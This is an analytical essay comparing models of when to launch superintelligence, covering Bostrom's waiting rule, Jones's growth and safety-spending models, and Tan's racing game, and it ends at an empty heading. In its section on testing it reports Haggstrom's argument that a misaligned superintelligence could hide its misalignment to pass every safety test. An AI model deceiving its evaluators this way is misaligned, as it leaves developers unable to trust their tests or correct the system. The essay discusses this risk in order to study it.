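Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it falls by 1 percent a year, the threshold is about 69 percent, so launching immediately is best under the model. Waiting a year would cut the launch risk by only half a percentage point. During that year the average person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying and missing a launch that had a 50 percent chance of success, an expected loss of 1.25 percentage points.

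If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes five percentage points and is clearly worthwhile. The yearly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after about 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6 percent, further waiting is no longer worthwhile. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is about 3.9 years. The best wait is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

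Binder's formula gives much longer waits from the same starting point. The next table assumes a background risk to humanity of 0.1 percent a year. The comparison is an illustrative calculation that neither Binder nor Bostrom published.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch at this risk, for living people | Wait from 50% | Launch at this risk, for humanity's survival | Wait from 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
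| 1% | 69% | none | 9.0% | 170 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 0.1% | 8.4 years |

Two people could agree about everything in the first column and still disagree by decades about when to launch. In the middle row, the person-affecting rule allows a launch at a risk of nearly one in five, because each year of delay exposes every living person to a 2.5 percent risk of death. The impersonal rule requires waiting until the risk is below one in a hundred. By then, at Bostrom's death rate, about 61 percent of the people alive at the start would have died.

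The 0.1 percent background risk is a guess. The charity evaluator GiveWell used a similar model to ask how much extra AI risk an earlier arrival could justify. GiveWell cites a survey at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 points from advanced AI. If the other 14 points cover the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, the background risk is about 0.18 percent a year, which would shorten the 38-year wait to about 32 years.

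Those participants were probably more worried about extinction than most people, but the result does not depend strongly on the exact figure. When launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, a tenfold increase in background risk shortens the wait by about 22 years. A background risk of 1 percent a year would still justify waiting about 17 years. With only natural risks, the wait would be about a century.

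### Which assumptions matter most

With a launch risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best in Bostrom's model only because he assumes a death rate more than three times the current one. In the model, the decision to wait another year depends on the death rate in that year. At the current rate of about 0.76 percent, a year's delay would lose less than 0.4 percentage points to deaths, while safety progress would reduce the launch risk by half a point, so some delay would be justified.

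If safety progress were faster, at 10 percent a year, the current death rate would give a launch threshold of about 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent. The threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older. The best wait would therefore be longer than Bostrom's 9.4 years but shorter than 20.

The figure of 1,400 years matters less than several commenters thought, including one who called it arbitrary and suggested that a million or a billion years would make the model recommend immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Even if successful launches made people immortal, the threshold in the 10 percent case would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, and the wait would fall from 9.4 to 9.1 years. When the benefit is very large, people mainly want to maximise their chance of getting it, and they could miss it through a failed launch as well as by dying beforehand.

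The best launch date changes more if the gain in lifespan is small. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the best wait would be about 19 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether superintelligence would greatly extend life, but hardly at all on whether it would add a thousand years or a million.

Another commenter suspected that the model might postpone the launch for ever. It might give a best wait of three years today and another three years when someone ran it again next year. This does not happen in the basic model, because the launch risk falls in the meantime while the threshold stays the same. Bostrom does worry that real decision-makers might keep postponing. The people in charge might also always be fairly young and healthy, and each new group might have its own reasons to wait.

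Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait before launch considerably longer. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait would then grow from 9.4 to about 19.6 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 18.6 to about 6 percent.

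Waiting 12 years instead of 9.4 is a much smaller sacrifice, but it would still reduce the chance of extinction by more than four percentage points. It would lower life expectancy by only about 1 percent, because life expectancy changes very little near its maximum. Someone who cares mainly about living people but would accept a small loss for the sake of humanity's survival should therefore wait longer than Bostrom's formula implies.

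### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

In the basic model, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year. Bostrom then gives later years less weight, next allows for life to be better after the launch, and finally assumes people are averse to risk. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the row above, and the starting risk is always 50 percent.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
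|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic model | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting reduces the value of the long life that a successful launch would bring much more than the value of an ordinary life. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy count as only about 33 years, while 40 years count as about 18. A launch with a 50 percent risk is then worth about 16 years, less than the 18 years people would have without it. If the choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting therefore favors delay if life after the launch is no better than life before it.

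If life would be better after the launch, people gain in every year that follows it, so impatience can become a reason to launch earlier. In the 10 percent column, doubling the quality of life shortens the wait from 11.3 to 6.7 years, and making life ten times better shortens it to 4.1 years. No improvement would bring the wait below about 3.6 years, because launching while the danger is too high would still forfeit the improvement.

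To model risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that additional years of life become less valuable as people have more of them. He uses a standard formula for utility, a measure of how much someone values an outcome:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, and a higher γ means more caution. He takes γ = 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. Doubling x then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling x and immediate death, but would accept the gamble if the chance of doubling rose above 60 percent.

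Many people would refuse that gamble too. In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Haggstrom suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent and think the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, and answers to such a hypothetical question may not reveal much about what people would choose if the treatment existed. But the estimates Bostrom takes from health economics come from decisions about ordinary lifespans, and he has to extrapolate from them to a choice between extinction and a life many times longer than anyone has lived.

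Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores most of what people want beyond their own well-being. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because younger people may want an earlier launch for their parents and grandparents, while older people may want a later one for their grandchildren. That may be true among people who are already alive, but it doesn't apply to Haggstrom's wish that humanity should have future generations at all, because nobody has a matching wish on behalf of the dying that would offset it.

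### Moving quickly, then pausing

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today. Since nobody has built it yet, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest at the start of Phase 2. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and try to predict which findings will still apply. Once the real system exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, change it, and perhaps use it to help with alignment research. Bostrom calls this rapid early progress a "safety windfall". Progress slows as researchers use up the easiest improvements.

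In his examples, launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, then by 25 percent over the next year. After that it falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and then by 2 percent a year. The risk is therefore about 30 percent lower after 3.6 months and nearly 50 percent lower after 1.3 years. At 5 percent a year, the next five years remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

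Bostrom combines these rates with the previous table's assumptions about discounting, better lives and risk aversion. If the system already exists and safety later improves by 5 percent a year, the best pause is 1.3 years when the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years when it is 80 percent.

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumed that safety progress slows at those points. The model shows that a pause should usually last while safety is improving quickly and end when that improvement slows. We can't use it to predict whether that would take a few months or twenty years, because nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make a superintelligence safer.

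Bostrom then allows people to shorten Phase 1 as well. Suppose the system is ten years away, the risk of launching it today would be 50 percent, and research before it exists would reduce that risk by 5 percent a year. Without acceleration, the risk would be about 30 percent when the system arrived and about 16 percent after a pause of 1.3 years. If developers could build the system immediately, the best policy in the model would be to build it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. This would bring the launch forward by ten years and raise the extinction risk by about ten percentage points.

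That result assumes the safety windfall would be equally large without the ten years of earlier research. Soares's argument about long sequences of alignment work gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers who had spent a decade developing theories and tests might learn much more from the first months with a superintelligence than researchers starting from scratch. If so, hurrying through Phase 1 would make Phase 2 less useful.

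Developers also need to be able to pause when the time comes. A company could use its lead over its rivals to do this, but Bostrom says the leading companies are at most months apart. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need cooperation or government action, and he lists many ways attempts to impose one could go wrong. A plan that accelerates Phase 1 in the hope of a later pause may only achieve the acceleration.

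The months before a launch could also be unusually dangerous. Nearly superintelligent systems might help people make bioweapons, spread autonomous weapons or make a major war more likely. If the death rate doubled to 5 percent a year during Phase 2, the best pause in the scenario above would shorten from 6.3 to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 80 percent, and from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a starting risk of 20 percent. A lower death rate, for example from better medicine, would make longer pauses attractive.

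### Letting tests decide

Because a decision-maker would not know the launch risk exactly, Bostrom adds a version in which the risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 40 percent risk has a 40 percent chance of failing.

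Before any work or testing, the average risk over the seven possibilities is 50 percent. The work before the first test takes about two months and reduces this to 40 percent. A pass then lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent, according to Bayes' rule for revising a probability given new evidence. One test therefore changes the estimate considerably, although a pass cannot show that the system is safe.

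Bostrom computes the best response to every series of test results by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the example where the system already exists and the later stage of research reduces risk by 5 percent a year, the average pause is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent.

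Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay. Without tests, the best fixed pause in that example is 3.9 years, and the average risk at launch is about 23 percent. With tests, the average pause is about 5 years and the risk about 21 percent. If risk falls by 10 percent a year in the later stage instead, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, but the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are better off with tests in both cases, because tests help them avoid delaying systems that are probably safe and launching ones that are probably unsafe.

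The gains are small, about 3 percent of expected utility in these two examples and less in the others. Bostrom attributes this partly to how rare and insensitive his tests are. He also leaves out the benefit that a failed test can show researchers what to fix.

But his model may give too much weight to a passed test, because it assumes that a dangerous system fails at a rate that matches its danger, however many tests it has already taken. Criticizing Dario Amodei in the same essay, Haggstrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence. It could then pass every test, and each pass would wrongly make the developers more confident. Such tests help only if researchers can detect the deception or examine the system in ways it cannot anticipate.

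### What the advice amounts to

Bostrom sums up his conclusions as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards a system they could launch and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. One commenter compared this to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment. The comparison is fair if nobody knows at what point a system becomes dangerous. That might happen during training or internal use, before anyone has decided to launch the system, but in Bostrom's model, all of the risk from the system itself comes at a single launch.

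Bostrom acknowledges that a real launch may be gradual, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom considers this disclaimer a way to avoid responsibility. He thinks readers will take the paper as an argument for acceleration, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. A commenter predicted that people would quote the paper in a similar way, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

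Haggstrom also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom told commenters that a patient can decide whether to have an operation and still want someone to work out the odds. He thinks it is likewise useful to study the consequences of different launch dates, whoever ought to choose the date. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand for consent.

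Commenters objected most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only existing people. One said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. That overstates the problem, because the formula favors a gamble only when the chance of success is high enough, and earlier generations had almost no chance. But the formula does give no weight to the people who would never have been born if such a gamble had failed.

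Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated morality, or one group in a "moral parliament" where different ethical views bargain with each other. He had examined the impersonal view on its own in earlier work. He has not said how much weight each view should get. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, both views favor waiting, and a compromise would probably lie between the 9 years that suit living people and the 38 that suit humanity's survival.

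## Economic models of growth, safety spending and racing

Bostrom's waiting rule weighs a safer launch against the deaths that occur during the wait. Economists add income to the problem, asking how much danger extra wealth is worth and how much wealth people should give up to reduce that danger. Most of their models assume a single planner who chooses for everyone, which matters a great deal when there are rivals.

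### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how long to run it.

To compare the gain with the danger, Jones needs the value of a year of life. American estimates put it at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. The planner should keep running the AI as long as

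δ × v(c) < g

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. Jones works through two made-up values of the risk. At 1 percent a year, another year of AI brings an expected loss equivalent to 6 percent of consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so it is worth running. At 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, so the planner should never switch AI on.

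As people get richer, v(c) rises, because extra goods matter less to them and being alive to enjoy what they have matters more. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the planner should stop when v(c) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, Jones's parameter for how quickly the utility of extra consumption diminishes.

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer. This takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

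The growth rate and the yearly danger are the same in both cases. The answers differ because utility has no upper limit when γ is 1, but has one when γ is 2. In that second case, on Jones's figures, an average American would already have six-sevenths of all the utility that consumption could ever provide, so there is little more to gain by taking the risk.

Economists often use values of γ above 1, and Jones prefers them too. But they chose those values to describe how people value ordinary income. Someone who expects superintelligence to make life many times better in ways money cannot buy, as in some of Bostrom's examples, would reject the limit and accept more risk.

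Poorer people would also accept more risk. With γ at 2, an average American should refuse the AI if its risk is above about 1.7 percent a year. The limit is 4 percent for someone who consumes half as much and about 0.8 percent for someone who consumes twice as much. These limits assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, so they are of little use for judging an AI whose profits go mainly to people who are already rich.

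### Why longer lives raise the tolerable risk

Jones then considers an AI with a one-off launch risk. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people die at a rate of 1 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If the launch succeeds, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest launch risk the planner should accept.

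| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of more than one in four. This is because a second car is worth less than the first, while in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year lived at the same standard. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how long people can expect to live.

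Most of the effect comes from longer life alone. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another percentage point, so the planner effectively discounts at 2 percent. Halving the death rate lowers that rate to 1.5 percent. If consumption stayed constant, the future would then be worth a third more, enough to justify a 25 percent launch risk.

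With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future by lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if the AI doesn't extend lives, as one would expect when an enormous future is at stake. But if the AI does extend lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because all later generations would live longer too and, with births unchanged, there would be more people.

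Jones's planner must launch now or never, which explains the apparent conflict with Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* that anyone who cares about the distant future should accept long delays for small gains in safety. If the planner refuses a 90 percent risk, nobody will ever live to 200. Refusing would sacrifice far less if the launch could wait 50 years or if ordinary medicine could eventually halve the death rate. The model therefore gives a patient planner no reason to take such a gamble when waiting is possible.

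Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. A forum post extends the model in his paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, to allow a pause for safety work. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, the post's author found that a pause was best under some of the assumptions.

### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income society should spend on making AI safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

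American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, this would be about 6 percent of income a year. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

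But people should pay that much only if the money would remove the whole risk. Jones assumes that without safety spending there is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years, and that no amount of money can remove more than half of it. In his model, spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and spending a second year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. With no weight on future generations, he finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

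He repeats the calculation with other assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

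More effective safety work can reduce the best budget, as the 12.5 percent figure shows, because less money then removes most of the risk. But if safety work is very ineffective, the best budget is zero. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third.

These budgets look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption people give up to pay for it.

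If the calculation counts all ten years of lost consumption, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety in the baseline case, so the best budget is zero. Jones's 15.8 percent is then optimal at a starting risk of 10 percent. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At the original 1 percent risk, counting one future generation would justify spending about 3 percent of GDP, rather than 29.5 percent. A very large budget is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed, or if we give some weight to people not yet born.

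A smaller budget might still be an excellent investment. One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, probably far more than alignment researchers could use well now. Jones's formula assumes that the hundredth billion dollars reduces risk about as much as the first. If a few good projects could remove much of the danger, they would be worth funding even if spending a tenth of GDP would be wasteful.

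In this model, people fund safety by consuming less, and AI advances at its usual pace. Safety and speed therefore don't compete, which is also true of Gan's model when the compute comes from customers.

### Growing out of danger

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a planner who refuses the AI avoids all risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if progress stopped today, humanity would still have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. Even if the yearly risk from these technologies were small, they would almost certainly destroy us eventually. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

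They begin with a model in which the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. If Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, the risk that humanity accumulates over all time is

∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Speed is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each level. Suppose humanity must pass through a period of technological development that carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and will be safe afterward. If the period lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is about 61 percent. At double the speed, it lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78 percent. If no later technology brings safety, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So in this model, moving faster along the same path either helps or makes no difference.

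That leaves open why more advanced technology should ever be safer. Aschenbrenner proposed an answer in the paper's original version, which he wrote alone in 2020. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", when our technology is advanced enough to destroy us but we aren't yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the odds of long-run survival, because richer people are willing to sacrifice more consumption to stay alive. Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution, which rises as countries industrialise and falls once they can afford to clean up.

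In the later model, society can give up some potential consumption for safety. If it consumes a fraction x of what technology level A allows, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. When technology quadruples, the risk also quadruples unless society responds. Halving x cancels the increase, and people still consume twice as much as before. They can therefore become both richer and safer, and if they care enough about survival, the risk falls quickly enough that humanity may last indefinitely.

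Aschenbrenner also writes in the 2020 abstract that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable, however much society spends, if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

### When the danger comes from advancing AI

The argument for speed depends on everything that affects the risk speeding up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, it does not. The yearly risk is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, t is time in years, and protective measures improve with time no matter how fast other technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If people speed up its growth to (1 + t)^1.5, the chance falls to zero.

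Alignment research may be a protective measure of this kind. If parts of it need many years of sequential work, as Soares argues, speeding up AI development brings the launch forward but not the knowledge needed to make it safe. Greater wealth doesn't solve this problem if money can't shorten the work.

Their first model also assumes that risk depends on the level of technology and not on how fast people advance it. This assumption is reasonable for existing nuclear weapons, which are dangerous every year whether or not anyone develops new ones, but not for launch risk, which comes from the step to superintelligence itself. Taking that step sooner does not reduce its danger, and may increase it if developers have had less time to prepare.

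The two economists discuss such risks separately. Suppose progress requires 20 dangerous experiments. At one a year, with a 1 percent risk each, the total risk is about 18 percent. Running two a year gives the same total if each experiment is as dangerous as before. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, because hurried teams make more mistakes, the total rises to about 33 percent.

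This does not make the slowest pace the safest. If humanity also faces a background risk of 0.25 percent a year until the experiments are finished, total risk is lowest at one experiment every two years, and going twice as fast or half as fast is worse. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper that draws the same conclusion. If hurrying adds danger in this way, the safest growth rate may have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as there is any background risk.

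In the abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the safest rate "may easily be high". This conclusion is about technology in general. Whether it holds for AI depends on how much a year of delay reduces the danger from the launch and how much it increases the danger from everything else.

McAleese tried to estimate both. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics. Together these add about 0.003 percent a year. He guesses that a year of alignment research cuts launch risk by one percentage point, roughly 300 times as much. If these were the only other dangers, even a 1,000-year delay would add only about 3 percent.

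New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord puts the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones. McAleese adds these up to about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from these other dangers, so building it before they arise could mean facing only the risk from AI.

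Because the two totals are similar, the case for hurrying looks stronger than it is. A short delay should be judged by the risk per year, and 8 percent spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 percent a year. At a launch risk of 50 percent, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by more than about 0.04 percentage points, a small fraction of the reduction McAleese guesses. But the other risks may not be spread evenly. If engineered viruses became much easier to make in the next few years, waiting through those years would be unusually dangerous. Alignment research may also slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, so McAleese does not extend his case for delay to hundreds of years.

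He also worries that delay could create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up while development is paused. Cheaper hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team, and would make it harder for them to agree on a safe pace.

### Rivals who fear the same catastrophe

Competition is the main objection to the hope that wealth will make people careful. On the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, in a discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, Carl Shulman argued that countries build dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered. Getting richer does not remove that fear. A planner for the whole world could buy safety with the extra wealth, but two rival governments might spend it on weapons.

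Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this problem for AI. Two rivals can each deploy an advanced system at a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned, and the leader wins a prize V while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D, whoever caused it. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

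The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better for the rival whenever V is greater than I / π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each side. If the prize is worth 30, deploying has an expected payoff of 24 − 20 − 10, or −6, while following a rival who deploys has an expected payoff of −20. Each side would therefore rather deploy than follow, even though the leader's expected payoff is lower than if nobody had built the system. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

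| Smallest prize that justifies deployment | Catastrophe costs each side 100 | Catastrophe costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| For a rival afraid of coming second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| For one side with no rival to fear | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| For a planner who counts both sides' losses | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse makes the planner much more careful but has no effect on the racing rivals, so the suicide region grows. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not stop the race unless it led to new rules. That conclusion is too strong even within the model, because a disaster could also persuade people that π is lower than they thought, which would raise the prize needed to justify deployment.

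The race gets worse if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a company thinks its system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent, deploying first seems to cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent. That reduction is worth 10 when the damage is 100, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the company would deploy for any prize, however small. Both companies can reason this way, and the more either fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to go first.

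The result depends on each side expecting that, if it waits, the other will deploy. If both wait, each gets zero, which is better than −6, so a side that is confident the other will wait should wait too. Tan describes a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that restraint can be stable when the cost of misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas in his the race is already under way. But rivals can still slow down during a race if they come to trust each other, and in 2026 companies held back some systems while their competitors carried on.

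Monitoring could supply some of that trust. If inspections showed that a rival was years from having a system to deploy, the leader could ignore the race and wait until deployment was worthwhile in its own right. Tan warns that near the end of the race, inspections could instead lead a country to rush out an unsafe system if it learned that its rival was about to win.

Tan therefore proposes changing the rivals' incentives. Developers could be required to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. For developers to be as cautious as the planner, the liability would have to be twice the damage a catastrophe would do to each side. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much if the catastrophe were the end of the world, but says smaller deposits would still make early deployment less attractive.

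The rivals could also agree to share the prize. In the example with damage of 100, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent would make both as cautious as the planner. If the damage were 1,000, the follower would need about 49 percent. Sharing the prize would directly reduce the fear of coming second, which drives the race, but the follower has to believe that the winner will keep the agreement. It might be very hard to make a country or company with the only superintelligence do so, so the agreement would need enforcement that the winner could not later switch off.

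## Whether waiting could close the opportunity: the argument and the historical cases

Tan's rivals hurry because each fears coming second, while other people want to hurry because they fear missing the opportunity altogether. In arguments about AI, "window of opportunity" refers to at least four different periods.

The lifetime window closes for each person when they die. The stability window lasts until another catastrophe or a political breakdown ruins the chance of a good outcome. The permission window lasts as long as investors will fund superintelligence and the public and governments will let companies build it. The steering window lasts until AI systems do AI research on their own, while humans can still understand what they are building and change course.

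The lifetime, stability and permission windows are reasons to hurry. The steering window is a reason to delay, but the delay has to come before machines take over the research. After that, it may be too late to help or impossible to arrange.

### How soon the windows might close

The timing models already include the lives lost when the lifetime window closes, as people die before the benefits arrive. The window never closes for humanity as a whole, because there will be new people to benefit.

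The stability window is harder to judge. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought estimates that, if AI did not take over, the 2035 future would be worth 30 to 50 percent more than the 2027 one and 55 to 90 percent more than the 2045 one.

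A later date means more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and war between great powers. But the 2045 future has low value mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by then. The problem with the 2027 future is that a handful of people might end up with most of the power.

On these estimates, waiting eight years helps and waiting another ten does harm, so the stability window is no reason to rush. The numbers are judgements, and a reader who trusts American companies no more than the Chinese government would have much less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045. Forethought also expects AI to advance more slowly after automation if automation comes late, partly because a late date would mean the research is difficult. A pause changes the date without making the research harder, so it might not bring that benefit.

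Forethought also considers the possibility that the current way of training AI is unusually safe, in which case a long delay could give developers time to replace it with a more dangerous one. Today's systems learn first from human writing, which gives them a good grasp of human values, while a system that had learned only by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. Even so, Forethought expects the risk of an AI takeover to be lower on longer timelines.

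Many people who build AI are worried about the steering window. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down later, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

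According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further in November. He sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. He also worries that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release, thieves might steal it.

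Bostrom advises pausing once the real system exists, but if Christiano is right about theft, developers might be unable to take advantage of such a pause. In that case, the time before the system exists would be valuable partly because people could use it to make a later pause possible, by improving security and building ways to check that rivals had stopped.

Forecasts differ on how much of that time is left. In *It’s still up to us in 2027*, the podcast host Rodriguez warns of a possible point of no return within 12 to 18 months, after which companies might have smarter-than-human models that nobody could control or switch off. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives that year.

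An extra eight years could allow much more preparation. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Safety might not improve as much, because that depends on how well the extra people and money are used, and some of the work may take a fixed number of years regardless of resources.

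### How a pause could become permanent

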